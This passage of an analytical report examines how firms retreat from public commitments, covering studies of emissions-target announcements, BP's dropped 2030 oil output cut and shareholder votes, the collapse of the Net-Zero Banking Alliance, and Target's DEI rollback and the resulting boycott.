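*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a second paper by the researchers who studied the 2020 targets, reports a different result for share prices. It identifies 2,417 announcements from companies around the world and finds an average abnormal return of −0.235% over five days. The fall was larger for firms with a more credible record, such as those whose emissions data an outsider had checked. Firms whose shares fell further later cut their emissions more relative to their size. Investors apparently believed these companies' targets and disliked the expense of meeting them.

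The two studies may have found opposite signs because their samples differ. Bauer and colleagues studied American firms, and most of the pledges they found described investments in new technology, whereas Jiang and colleagues searched worldwide for headlines that named a target year. For a company worth $10 billion, the gain in the American study is between $14 million and $34 million. If investors reversed that gain when the company dropped its pledge, the loss would be small compared with the cost of rebuilding a factory. If the other study is right, shareholders might welcome the company dropping its target.

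### Revealing a plan and being bound by it

A company can announce a target because it already intends to make the cuts, or because it wants the announcement to hold it to them later. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, set out both possibilities in a study of companies worldwide between 2011 and 2019. They found that companies did reduce their emissions further after committing. But within any given industry, companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit, and a company became less likely to commit as its own emissions rose. The effect on total corporate emissions was small. (Bauer and colleagues found that heavier emitters were the more likely ones to pledge in the United States, even within industries, so this pattern may not hold everywhere.)

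One of Bolton and Kacperczyk's examples is Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company that set a target of cutting its emissions relative to output by 40% between 2010 and 2020. By 2018 it had cut them by 42%. Abbott kept its promise, but that doesn't show whether the promise made it do anything it would rather not have done.

Pledges can predict lower emissions without binding any firm to cut them. Suppose ten firms promise to cut emissions by 20%. Seven have already ordered cleaner equipment and would make the cut anyway. The other three have no plan, cut nothing, and lose nothing by breaking their promise. The ten firms' emissions fall by 14% on average, while emissions at firms that made no pledge stay the same. Investors are right to treat a pledge as informative, because firms that make one are more likely to have a plan.

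A promise is tested when keeping it becomes harder than a firm expected, and the targets that disappeared are some of the best evidence available on what firms do then. Firms whose targets disappeared were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, so when a promise conflicted with a firm's plans, the firm often dropped the promise. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some firms that fell behind may have caught up because of their target, and nobody can observe what they would have done without one.

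Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, also doubt that announcing a target is enough to commit a firm to meeting it. They point out that a company's emissions can fall because the local electricity grid got cleaner or because a merger changed the company's structure. Some firms also attach conditions to their targets that they can cite if they fall short. Constellation Energy, for example, has committed to making all its electricity carbon-free by 2040, "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

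Managers' pay may do more to bind a firm. In the worldwide study of announcements, among companies whose share prices fell when they announced a target, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to make significant cuts in emissions relative to their size. With such pay, the people who decide whether to keep the promise lose some of their own money if they break it. But boards that adopt it may care more about emissions to begin with, so it could be another sign of an existing plan.

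Many more targets fall due in 2030. In *Emission Impossible* (2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Of those with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. Some will still meet their targets, but many will soon have to either spend heavily to cut emissions or break their promise. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies had set larger cuts over time but had also given themselves longer to make them, from about five years in the early 2010s to more than eleven by 2018 and 2019.

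### What voters say about retreat

Voters sound much less forgiving than the 2020 results suggest. *Consumer Attitudes on Corporate Climate Action*, from C2ES, a nonprofit that campaigns for climate action and works with companies on it, reports an October 2025 survey of 2,000 registered American voters. Asked about companies that pull back from climate commitments under pressure from the Trump administration, 71% of respondents called this behaviour "opportunistic" or "wrong". About four in ten said they would be less likely to buy from a company that rolled back its commitments or stopped investing in clean energy.

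The survey, like the crisis experiments, described the retreat to people and recorded only what they said. Almost nobody heard about the failures of 2020, and Christensen and colleagues found that sales rarely fall even when misconduct makes the news. Companies may also lose customers by cutting emissions, since about a quarter of the voters in the same survey said they had stopped buying from a company because it took steps to reduce its environmental impact.

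People can also disapprove of a retreat because they like the policy, whether or not the company made a promise. Respondents with little sympathy for the policy are the most useful for separating this from disapproval of the inconsistency itself. C2ES identified 253 Republicans who associated climate terms with a progressive agenda, and 49% of them called retreat opportunistic. This could reflect an inconsistency cost, but 71% of the same group thought companies were doing too little or the right amount to reduce their climate impact, so they were not clearly opposed to the policy.

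The survey's answer choices also left out the possibility that a target had become too expensive. Respondents could call a retreat necessary because the risks of attack were too great, reasonable because companies should avoid confrontation, opportunistic because companies could abandon efforts they had never really wanted, or wrong because companies should stand behind their principles. Yet when The Conference Board asked sustainability executives what was likely to make their companies change or delay a target, the most common answer, at 55%, was cost and competition for capital. A company that gives that reason may get a milder response than one that seems to be giving in to a president, just as leaders in the crisis experiments did when they could point to new information.

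## BP's retreat from its climate targets

Most companies that missed emissions targets in 2020 did so unnoticed, but BP, the British oil company, dropped its best-known climate target publicly. Its chief executive announced the change to investors in February 2025, and campaigners drove a lorry around central London to condemn it. The chance of detection, p, was therefore close to 1. Everyone who might have wanted to punish BP knew what it had done, but not all of them thought it deserved punishment.

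### From a 40% cut to more spending on oil

In 2020 BP pledged to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than it had in 2019. It also planned to raise its renewable generating capacity from 2.5 to 50 gigawatts, according to *UK Investor Opposition to BP Climate Shift* (2026), a report by Follow This, a campaign group that files climate resolutions at oil companies. The output pledge had a number and a date, so outsiders could easily tell whether BP was keeping it.

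Shareholders approved BP's net-zero plan in 2022, the first time the company had put it to a vote. The chair, Helge Lund, said the result gave BP "a clear mandate", S&P Global reported. In February 2023, after a period of record oil profits, BP reduced its planned cut in output to 25% without asking shareholders again. In February 2025 it announced a "reset" that raised the output goal again.

| Plan announced | Output planned for 2030, barrels a day | Compared with 2019 |
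|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.5 to 1.6 million | 40% lower |
| February 2023 | about 2.0 million | 25% lower |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million | roughly 10% lower |

These figures imply that BP produced about 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019, counting gas as its equivalent in oil. Production under the 2025 plan would still be below that level but, according to Follow This, around 60% above what BP's original plan assumed for 2030.

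BP also raised planned investment in oil and gas by about 20%, to $10 billion a year, and cut investment in cleaner energy to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, according to the BBC's *BP shuns renewables in return to oil and gas*. The chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone "too far, too fast" and had been wrong to expect a quick move away from fossil fuels. Leaders who gave this kind of excuse did well in the crisis experiments. BP kept its ambition to become a net-zero company by 2050, but that commits its present managers to much less than a 2030 target did.

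Shell had already made a smaller retreat. In June 2023 it dropped a plan to let its oil output fall by 1–2% a year until 2030. In March 2024 it loosened its 2030 target for emissions per unit of energy sold from a 20% cut to a 15–20% cut. Norway's Equinor also scaled back its plans for green investment. These retreats probably made BP's easier, because investors angry with BP could switch to fewer oil companies that had kept their word.

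### Investors who wanted the retreat

BP's shareholders had done worse than Shell's and Exxon's since the 2020 pledge. Over the five years to February 2025, BP returned 36% including dividends, while Shell returned 82% and Exxon 160%. The pledge may explain only part of the gap, but the gap gave critics of the strategy a strong argument.

Elliott, an American hedge fund known for forcing changes at companies, was the most powerful of these critics. It built a stake of about 5% in BP and pressed for more investment in oil and gas. *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote* (Herron, 2025) reports that Elliott thought the reset did not go far enough. BP's shares rose before the announcement and fell shortly after it. The fall could mean that investors disliked the broken promise, or that they had hoped for a bigger retreat.

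Other investors wanted BP to keep its targets, or at least to consult shareholders before dropping them. A group of 48 called for a vote on any plan to move away from renewables. BP did not hold one, and by the time it announced the reset, the deadline for shareholders to propose their own resolutions had passed (Net Zero Investor, *BP suffers historic shareholder rebellion at 2025 AGM*, 2025). Lund told shareholders that BP had consulted investors holding 75% of its institutional shares and that most did not want a vote (Argus Media, *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent*, 2025).

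That left the annual election of directors as the main way to protest. Lund had won 95.89% of the vote in 2024. In April 2025 he won 75.72%, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2025 poll results* (2025). Britain's corporate governance code asks a company to consult its shareholders and publish an update within six months when at least 20% of votes go against the board. In its July update, BP said that shareholders had "strongly supported" Lund's re-election and that their views had helped it choose his successor.

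### What the vote against Lund measured

The fall of 20 percentage points looks like an audience cost, but several things other than the broken promise contributed to it.

BP had announced on 4 April, 13 days before the meeting, that Lund would step down, so Herron called the protest "largely symbolic". Investors could vote against him without worrying about disrupting the company. Auchincloss, who had announced the reset and was staying to carry it out, won 97.28% of the vote. Even though about 4% of the shares represented at the meeting abstained on his re-election, this was a very mild reaction to the person most visibly responsible for breaking the promise.

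The investors who explained their votes also had different complaints. Follow This collected reasons from 29 asset managers outside Britain's ten largest. Of these, 25 criticised BP's climate policy, including 19 who mentioned the dropped commitments. Fifteen of the 29 objected that shareholders had not had a vote. But 12 of the 29 gave the same explanation word for word, so they were probably following a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

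Some investors were unhappy with the original promise. T. Rowe Price, an American asset manager, complained of "sustained underperformance" and did not mention the climate. The British asset manager abrdn welcomed BP's renewed focus on returns and criticised the design of its earlier strategy. Aviva Investors thought the board had set too many ambitious targets and had been slow to adjust them. Investors who object to a promise, or think the company should have abandoned it sooner, are not punishing the company for breaking it.

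Elliott may also have voted against Lund, who had been a key backer of the strategy it disliked. Elliott would not tell Net Zero Investor how it voted. Holders of only 58% of BP's shares voted, so a 5% stake would amount to about 8.6% of the votes cast. If Elliott voted against Lund, it accounted for more than a third of the opposition.

Most investors who objected to the reset seem to have wanted the targets for their own sake, so their votes reflect both dislike of the new policy and any inconsistency cost. Diandra Soobiah of Nest, a British pension fund, nearly described an inconsistency cost when she complained that BP had changed its strategy "three times in three years" and damaged trust in the board's commitments. But Nest also wanted BP to move to low-carbon energy. The clearest evidence of an inconsistency cost would come from an investor who had disliked the 40% cut and still punished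 BP for dropping it. Aviva comes closest, because it criticised both the old targets and the reset, but it also thought BP had changed course too slowly.

### The share price and the leadership

Follow This credits pressure from climate-minded shareholders for Lund's departure. Herron says Lund became vulnerable when Elliott's stake became public, because he had backed the unsuccessful earlier strategy. The timing fits Herron's account better, since Lund announced his departure before the protest vote, though Elliott and the climate-minded shareholders both had reasons to want him gone. If Herron is right, Lund lost his position largely because he made the promise.

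BP has changed leaders several times since it made its climate pledge in 2020, but there is no good evidence that any of them lost a job for breaking it. Bernard Looney, the chief executive who made the pledge, had already left when BP dropped the target. The company had dismissed him for failing to disclose past relationships with colleagues. Albert Manifold became chair in October 2025, and Meg O'Neill replaced Auchincloss in April 2026 with a mission to concentrate on oil and gas. The board fired Manifold in May. In June, major investors still did not know exactly why, according to Offshore Engineer's *BP Faces Investor Questions Over Removal of Former Chair* (2026). Ian Tyler, the interim chair, became permanent chair in September.

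BP's shares recovered, rising more than 30% in dollar terms between the start of 2026 and late April, the second-largest gain among the five biggest Western oil companies (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). Ferman partly credits the return to oil and gas, but energy prices had also surged during the war in Iran, which would have helped an oil company whatever it had promised. The rise therefore does not prove that investors rewarded the retreat, though it makes a large and lasting penalty from them unlikely.

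### The obligations BP could not drop

BP also had two older climate obligations, and these came from its shareholders. At the 2015 annual meeting, 98.28% of votes supported a resolution that directed BP to add five topics to its yearly reporting. As set out in As You Sow's *BP* (2015), the topics were:

- how BP manages emissions from its operations
- how its assets would fare under the International Energy Agency's scenarios
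- its low-carbon research and investment
- its performance indicators and executives' incentives
- its positions on climate policy

Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, proposed another resolution in 2019, which won 99.14% of the vote with the board's support. The resolution requires BP to describe each year a strategy that "the Board considers, in good faith," to be consistent with the Paris climate agreement, according to BP's *AGM Information* (2019).

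Both were special resolutions, which need 75% of the votes cast. Once passed, a special resolution of this kind becomes part of the company's constitution, the rules that bind its directors. The board acknowledged this in its notice for the 2026 meeting, reproduced in *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C* by PRI, an international network of investors. To escape the obligations, management needed 75% of the votes again. The 2022 vote in favour of the net-zero plan did not bind the directors in this way, so management could change that plan by itself.

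In April 2026 the board asked shareholders to revoke both resolutions, arguing that newer climate reporting laws had largely replaced them. According to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026), 47.47% of votes were in favour. Holders of another billion shares abstained. If they had all voted with the board, support would have reached about 53%, a majority but far short of the 75% required.

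Shareholders did not necessarily care much about climate reporting. Rathbones, a wealth manager, wanted to preserve the link to the Paris agreement in the 2019 resolution, and Lothian Pension Fund also objected that the board had combined two separate resolutions into one vote. Many were angry that BP had kept a resolution from Follow This and a group of investors off the agenda, when Shell had accepted an almost identical one. Wilson (2026), in *BP's AGM votes*, attributes the revolt mainly to BP's failure to explain this decision. The results fit this reading well. A proposal to change the company's articles, including a move to allow online-only meetings, won 47.12%, almost the same share as the climate proposal. O'Neill, by contrast, won 96.76%, which means that few shareholders were rejecting the move back to oil.

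Those mixed motives make the vote hard to interpret as a judgement on BP's climate policy, but they did not affect the outcome. An audience cost depends on enough people caring about the broken promise to impose a loss, whereas a quarter of the votes going against the board, for any reason, was enough to keep the legal obligations in place. BP's management twice dropped targets it had set itself, but it could not drop obligations that shareholders had written into the company's constitution.

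Requiring 75% shareholder approval might have protected the output target less well. If BP had needed that approval to abandon the 40% cut, and investors had voted as they did on Lund, management would have won with 75.72%. Shareholders might have voted differently on the target itself, but they had also shown little interest in imposing such a requirement. A 2023 resolution asking BP to align its 2030 targets for the emissions of its customers and suppliers with the Paris agreement won 16.75% of the vote, Morningstar reported. Shareholders passed the reporting resolutions almost unanimously, presumably in part because reporting costs an oil company far less than leaving oil in the ground.

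The two surviving obligations require BP to report, not to cut emissions. Both were in force when BP weakened its output target in 2023 and again in 2025, and they prevented neither decision. The 2019 resolution also lets the board judge whether the strategy is consistent with the Paris agreement, so an outsider who disagrees would have to show that the directors did not honestly believe it was consistent. But the obligations make it harder for BP to stop reporting, as 320 companies did with their 2020 targets. Whatever plan BP presents at its next strategy day, on 15 December 2026, the board will have to explain in its annual reporting how it fits the Paris agreement.

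## The banks' net-zero alliance

Unlike BP, the banks made their climate promise together. A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company usually loses the business to a rival, so refusing costs it money and may not reduce emissions. If its rivals have made the same promise, the oil company has fewer other lenders and the bank loses less by refusing. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks from 23 countries, according to the UN's environment agency (UNEP, 2021). By October 2024 it had 144 members, which held 41% of the world's banking assets, but it closed a year later.

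### What the banks promised

Each member's chief executive signed the *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021), written by UNEP FI, the UN finance body that ran the alliance. The bank promised to bring its own emissions and those of the companies it financed into line with net zero by 2050 and a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Members had 18 months to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors they financed and 36 months to add other sectors, according to UNEP FI. At first the pledge covered only loans and investments on a bank's own books, so a bank could help an oil company sell bonds without counting the emissions.

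Members reported their own progress each year, and UNEP FI reviewed the reports. They also had to get an outside body to validate their targets within four years of joining, or by April 2025 for the founding members. The target-setting guidelines applied on a "comply-or-explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave a reason. The banks also signed the statement in the expectation that governments would keep their own climate commitments, which gave them an excuse for missing the goal.

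The alliance could remove a bank that did not report. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, could not tell whether a bank that reported but missed its targets faced any sanction. They still considered the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, perhaps the strictest.

### Did members lend differently?

Outsiders could easily see which banks had joined, but not whether joining changed their lending. Sastry and her co-authors could check this because they had access to the European Central Bank's register of company loans, which records the lender, borrower, amount and interest rate. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. They were mostly very large and together accounted for over 60% of European bank lending. In 2018, before the alliance existed, mining (including oil, gas and coal) made up 1.39% of their worldwide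 lending, compared with 0.47% for other banks.

In an earlier 2024 version of the paper, published by the European Central Bank, Sastry and colleagues found that members' lending to the sectors they had targeted fell by about 20% after they joined. The drop could mean that members kept their promise, but lending to a sector can also fall because companies in it want fewer loans. The researchers therefore compared how lending changed in targeted and other sectors, at members and at non-members.

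Suppose a member's lending falls by 20% in its targeted sectors and by 7% elsewhere, a gap of 13 points. If non-members' lending falls by 18% in the same sectors and by 5% elsewhere, the gap is also 13 points, and the promise has made no difference. The researchers' strictest test also compares loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year, so a fall in that company's demand for loans affects both. In this test, joining the alliance had no significant effect on lending to targeted sectors. Members were about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to start lending to new companies in those sectors, and they did not charge polluting companies significantly higher interest rates.

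The second 2024 version, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, leaves out the 20% figure and adds two tests. The first, which uses data on loans for individual power projects such as wind farms, shows no significant increase in members' lending for renewables compared with other banks. The second covers 844 companies that must report their emissions under the EU's carbon market. Those whose main bank had joined did not cut emissions significantly more than the rest. The paper's conclusions were the same when Rachedi (2025) discussed it at a conference that June.

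The researchers write that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects", but some of the tests are much more precise than others:

| Outcome | What the estimates allow (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Lending to targeted sectors | A cut of at most 2.7% |
| Worldwide lending to mining | A cut of at most about 4% |
| Emissions of members' borrowers | A cut of up to about 8% |
| Members' lending for renewable power | Anything from a 27% fall to a 62% rise |

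The evidence that members did not withdraw from polluting sectors is therefore strong, but the evidence on renewables is weak. The loan data also end in 2023, about two years after most members joined and seven years before their targets were due. In these data, a bank that planned to make its cuts late would look the same as one that planned none.

Joining seems to have improved members' ratings. After the alliance began, their average overall rating from MSCI, which scores companies on environmental and social matters, rose by more than half a grade, and their average environmental score rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. This test had no comparison group, so ratings may have been rising at other banks too. But companies that announced emissions targets for 2020 also got better scores before anyone knew whether they would meet them.

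### The collapse

As early as 2022, American banks threatened to leave because Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges, wanted strict targets for phasing out fossil fuels. By February 2023 Triodos, a Dutch sustainable bank and another member, was complaining that the alliance had dropped the campaign's requirements.

The large departures began after Donald Trump won the American presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* (2025), and Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley followed. Rives (2025) reported in *With JPMorgan gone, all major US banks have now left global climate* that JPMorgan Chase left on 7 January 2025 and that only three small American banks remained in the alliance. Canada's six largest banks had gone by the end of the month, ESG Dive (2025) reported, and Japanese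 banks left too, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The banks in this wave had held 39% of the alliance's total assets, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*.

In April 2025 the alliance loosened its rules, letting members set targets in line with the Paris agreement's upper limit of "well below" 2°C rather than strictly 1.5°C. But HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). Its guide to setting targets is still available, but the current edition does not mention the alliance or its signatories.

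### Legal pressure and the banks' reasons

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A bank can stop lending to coal mines on its own, but if dozens of banks agree to stop, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. Rivals that jointly promise restraint may face this objection, including AI companies that issue joint statements about slowing down. NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare* describes warnings from American state officials that climate alliances could be breaking antitrust law. A similar alliance of insurers had already lost half its members in 2023, and the German insurer Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks" when it left.

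Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* cites Frances Sawyer of the consultancy Pleiades Strategy, who thought that such legal cases lacked solid grounds but that the fear of being called to a hearing had a chilling effect. A bank can decide that membership is not worth the trouble even if it does not expect to lose in court.

Texas also applied pressure through a separate law that bars state bodies from signing contracts with banks that boycott the oil and gas industry. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether banks' membership of the alliance broke this law. After the banks left, Paxton's office said it had closed its reviews of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, according to Knight (2025), in *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance*. Leaving therefore removed a penalty that these four banks faced for membership.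 Federal officials later put similar pressure on companies' diversity programmes.

JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving, though it said it was focused on "pragmatic solutions" for low-carbon technology and energy security. Other banks cited legal risk and insisted that their climate goals were unchanged, according to IEEFA, an energy finance research institute.

For a while, most of the large American banks kept their climate goals after leaving the alliance. Wells Fargo dropped both its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets for the emissions it financed, as ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Drops Net Zero Goal* reported, but the other five still had theirs in March 2025. HSBC and UBS had already weakened some of their goals by the time they left. HSBC put its interim targets for financed emissions under review in February 2025 and postponed net zero in its own operations from 2030 to 2050. UBS postponed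 the same goal from 2025 to 2035.

TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a review of 36 large banks by researchers at the London School of Economics, found that the banks had reduced their overall climate ambition in the past three years and that some had cancelled commitments. None of the banks assessed in that period set a new 2030 target in 2026. Some slowdown was to be expected because the alliance's deadlines had pushed members to set targets early and 2030 is now close. The published summary does not compare banks that left the alliance with banks that stayed, so it cannot show whether leaving caused any of the retreat.

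Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) attributes the retreat more to business than to politics, because fossil fuels remained profitable and deep emissions cuts were expensive. But the loan data suggest that, at least until 2023, members had given up little or no fossil fuel lending because of the pledge. In late 2024 they faced an immediate political risk, while most of the cost of cutting emissions was still to come.

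### Why one exit led to another

The penalty for leaving an alliance depends on how many members remain. A bank that breaks its promise while many others are keeping theirs looks bad by comparison, but one more exit attracts little attention once most have left.

Suppose ten banks make a joint promise, and a bank that leaves loses $10 million for every other bank still in the alliance. Staying costs Bank A $95 million in legal risk and lost business, Bank B $85 million, Bank C $75 million and so on, down to $5 million for Bank J. The banks decide in order, starting with Bank A, whether to stay or leave.

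| Bank | Cost of staying | Other banks still in | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $95 million | 9 | $90 million |
| B | $85 million | 8 | $80 million |
| C | $75 million | 7 | $70 million |
| J | $5 million | 0 | $0 |

Bank A leaves because staying costs it $95 million, which is more than the penalty for leaving. At the start, Bank B would have lost $90 million by leaving, so it was better off staying. After A leaves, the penalty for B falls to $80 million, so B leaves too, followed by C and eventually the rest, through J. If staying had cost A $85 million, all ten banks would have stayed. The other nine banks' costs are the same in both cases, so a researcher who looked at each bank separately would not see why the alliance failed.

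A penalty that does not depend on the other members would prevent this. If each bank had also paid a $10 million deposit that it would lose by leaving, leaving would have cost Bank A a total of $100 million. Bank A would have stayed, and so would all the other banks.

The real exits fit this pattern fairly well. The American banks, which faced the most political pressure, left first. Barclays said it left because, with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", as Jezebel's *Big Banks Don’t See Upside in Climate Promises Anymore* reported. Share prices also suggest that staying became more expensive. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and found that the shares of banks still in the alliance did worse than expected on several of the dates when other banks announced their exits.

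The banks may also have been reacting to Trump's election instead of to each other. The election changed the outlook for all the American banks at once, so they could well have left within weeks of each other even if none had cared what the others did. The European exits are better evidence of unravelling because they came more than six months later and Barclays blamed the earlier ones. Still, HSBC, Barclays and UBS all do business in the United States, so American politics probably affected them too.

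Loosening the rules may have made things worse. It made staying easier for reluctant banks but made membership less valuable to committed ones. Triodos, which had complained about lax rules in 2023, also left. In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), called for binding rules to replace voluntary ones.

### What leaving cost

Researchers have not found a measurable cost to the banks that left. Hartanto and colleagues found no meaningful abnormal return, on average, when banks announced their exits, and the market tended to react more positively to exits by American banks than to others. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, also found no significant reaction to exits. But they found that founding members' shares fell by about 2% on average when the banks joined, which they interpret as a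 sign that investors thought the promise was credible but costly.

An unchanged share price doesn't rule out a penalty for leaving the alliance. If investors expected a bank to gain 1% in value from escaping its climate targets and lose 1% because customers and staff would trust it less, the two effects would cancel out. But if investors had still believed in 2024 that the pledge was expensive, they should have welcomed the exits more than they did. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem think the pledge had already lost credibility as the alliance weakened its rules and members left.

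Depositors are the audience most likely to have punished banks without investors noticing. Mazet-Sonilhac's *Banks Under Pressure* examines campaigns against France's seven largest banking groups between 2011 and 2020. Banks that campaigners criticised more for financing fossil fuels lost household deposits relative to the others, mostly after a 2017 rule made it easier to switch banks. These depositors were reacting to the loans, and the alliance did not yet exist, so the study does not show that anyone would leave a bank for breaking a commitment. It suggests that some customers will move their money when campaigners criticise their bank and switching is easy.

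## Company reversals on diversity after the 2024 US election

Shoppers can change shops more easily than depositors can change banks, so a retailer that breaks a popular promise is a good place to look for a customer penalty. In early 2025 many American companies, including several large retailers, retreated from public commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for programmes that try to recruit, promote and buy from a wider range of people. The retreat infuriated some customers and pleased others, while the new Trump administration was threatening companies that kept such programmes. The discount chain Target lost visitors faster than its main rivals, so it is the strongest candidate for a real customer penalty.

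### What companies had promised

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. Companies responded with a surge of donations, diversity initiatives and statements of support. In *We analyzed racial justice statements from the 500 largest US companies*, Tomaskovic-Devey, Quesada Velazco and Young call this surge unprecedented.

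Target set up a five-year initiative called Racial Equity Action and Change (REACH) to help Black employees' careers and support Black communities. It had already been setting public diversity goals on a rolling basis for nearly a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Target Pulls Back Diversity Programs as Trump Takes Aim at DEI* (2025). In 2021 it also promised to invest $2 billion in Black-owned businesses.

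Companies had made these commitments partly to suit the people who ran and owned them. *The Political Economy of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (McCarty and Steel, 2026) found that the political leanings of a company's leaders strongly predicted its DEI commitments, as did ownership by the three biggest asset managers in the years when those investors publicly supported DEI.

### Executive Order 14173

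Trump signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025) on 21 January 2025, the day after taking office. The order tells federal agencies to act against "illegal" DEI but does not ban DEI itself. It also revokes a 1965 order that was the basis for requiring affirmative action from federal contractors.

Contractors must now certify that they run no DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording exposes them to the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false statements to obtain public money. The order also told each agency to identify up to nine large organisations, including listed companies, that it might investigate.

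It did not define which programmes were illegal (Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, 2026, *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*). Although vague wording weakens a promise, it can make a threat stronger, because the threatened company cannot tell how much it has to give up to be safe.

### Ending, renaming or keeping

Companies changed their language faster than anything else. Delikat and colleagues found that 90% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 used "DEI" or a similar term in their annual filings to the financial regulator in 2024, but only 8% did by early 2026. The share with any diversity-related disclosure fell much less, from 97% to 55%, and three-quarters of the companies that still made such disclosures used the word "inclusion".

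Renaming a programme makes it less conspicuous to hostile officials, but makes it harder for supporters to tell whether the company has kept its promise. It also does not remove the legal risk. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, wrote to the 500 largest American companies to warn that programmes with new labels could still be unlawful.

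Estimates of how many companies retreated vary widely. A survey by the research group Catalyst and New York University's Meltzer Center suggested that eight in ten American companies were still committed to DEI, ESG Dive reported. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley counted 395 S&P 500 companies with some form of DEI in 2024 and only 54 that kept it after the order, according to The Emancipator (2026). A company that drops its hiring goals but keeps a mentoring scheme could count as committed in the first figure and as having retreated in the second.

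### Target's announcement and the boycott

On 24 January 2025 Target (2025) announced that it was ending its three-year diversity goals and would end REACH that year "as planned". It also stopped taking part in outside diversity surveys and renamed its "Supplier Diversity" team "Supplier Engagement". It described the changes as "staying in step with the evolving external landscape".

Target may have broken few specific promises. REACH was a five-year initiative nearing its end, and the company later said it would complete the $2 billion investment. The clearest change was that it would no longer set public goals. Many customers still felt betrayed, whereas almost nobody noticed when 88 companies clearly missed their 2020 emissions targets. Target's explanation probably didn't help, because it amounted to saying that the politics had changed. Leaders in the crisis experiments instead recovered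 their popularity by citing new information about the national interest.

Activists outside Target's headquarters called for a national boycott of the company on 30 January, according to Karnowski's *Target hit with national boycott call over decision to drop DEI initiatives* (2025). Jamal Bryant, the pastor of a large church near Atlanta, then organised a 40-day "fast" from Target during Lent. In April he called for a full boycott because the company had not met all the campaign's demands, according to Fortune's *Georgia pastor who led 40-day 'fast' against Target* (2025).

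The analytics firm Placer.ai estimates how many people visit shops. Newman (2025), in *Target backtracking its DEI efforts backfired*, published its figures for the three weeks after the announcement, compared with the same weeks a year earlier:

| Week beginning | Target | Walmart | Costco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | −4.0% | −2.7% | +5.8% |
| 3 February | −8.6% | −2.9% | +5.7% |
| 10 February | −3.9% | −1.4% | +4.6% |

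The timing is the best evidence for a penalty. Target's visits were up 5% to 11.8% in each of the first four weeks of the year, then fell in the first full week after the announcement. But Walmart's visits also fell that week, for the first time that year. Walmart had reduced its own DEI programmes and faced a weaker boycott, so its smaller fall could be a smaller penalty or a sign that shoppers were cutting back generally.

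Target's slump in visits lasted 11 weeks. *Target foot traffic is still down after 3 months* (Newman, 2025) reports that visits were down 9% from a year earlier in February, 6.5% in March and 3.3% in April. Calendar differences distort some of these comparisons. February 2024 had an extra day, which alone could account for about three points of the 9% fall. The first weekly gain came just before Easter, which had fallen in March the year before, and just after Target launched a popular range with the fashion brand Kate Spade.

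### What the boycott cost

Target's comparable sales, which exclude newly opened and closed stores, fell 3.8% in the three months to 3 May 2025, and its merchandise sales were $738 million lower than a year earlier (Target, 2025). At the company's gross margin of about 28%, that is roughly $210 million of lost gross profit. If sales would otherwise have been flat, the boycott cost Target at most that much in the quarter.

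The same results give good reasons to think that it cost less. Comparable sales had also fallen by 3.7% in the same quarter of 2024, when there was no DEI boycott. Store sales fell by 5.7%, only slightly more than the 4.8% a year earlier, while online sales grew by 4.7%, faster than before. Angry customers have no obvious reason to avoid Target's stores but keep using its website.

However, comparable sales had risen by 1.5% in the quarter before the announcement, according to Value the Markets' *Target sales drop in 1st quarter*, so Target may have been recovering when the boycott began. If so, the loss could be larger than $210 million, because sales would otherwise have grown.

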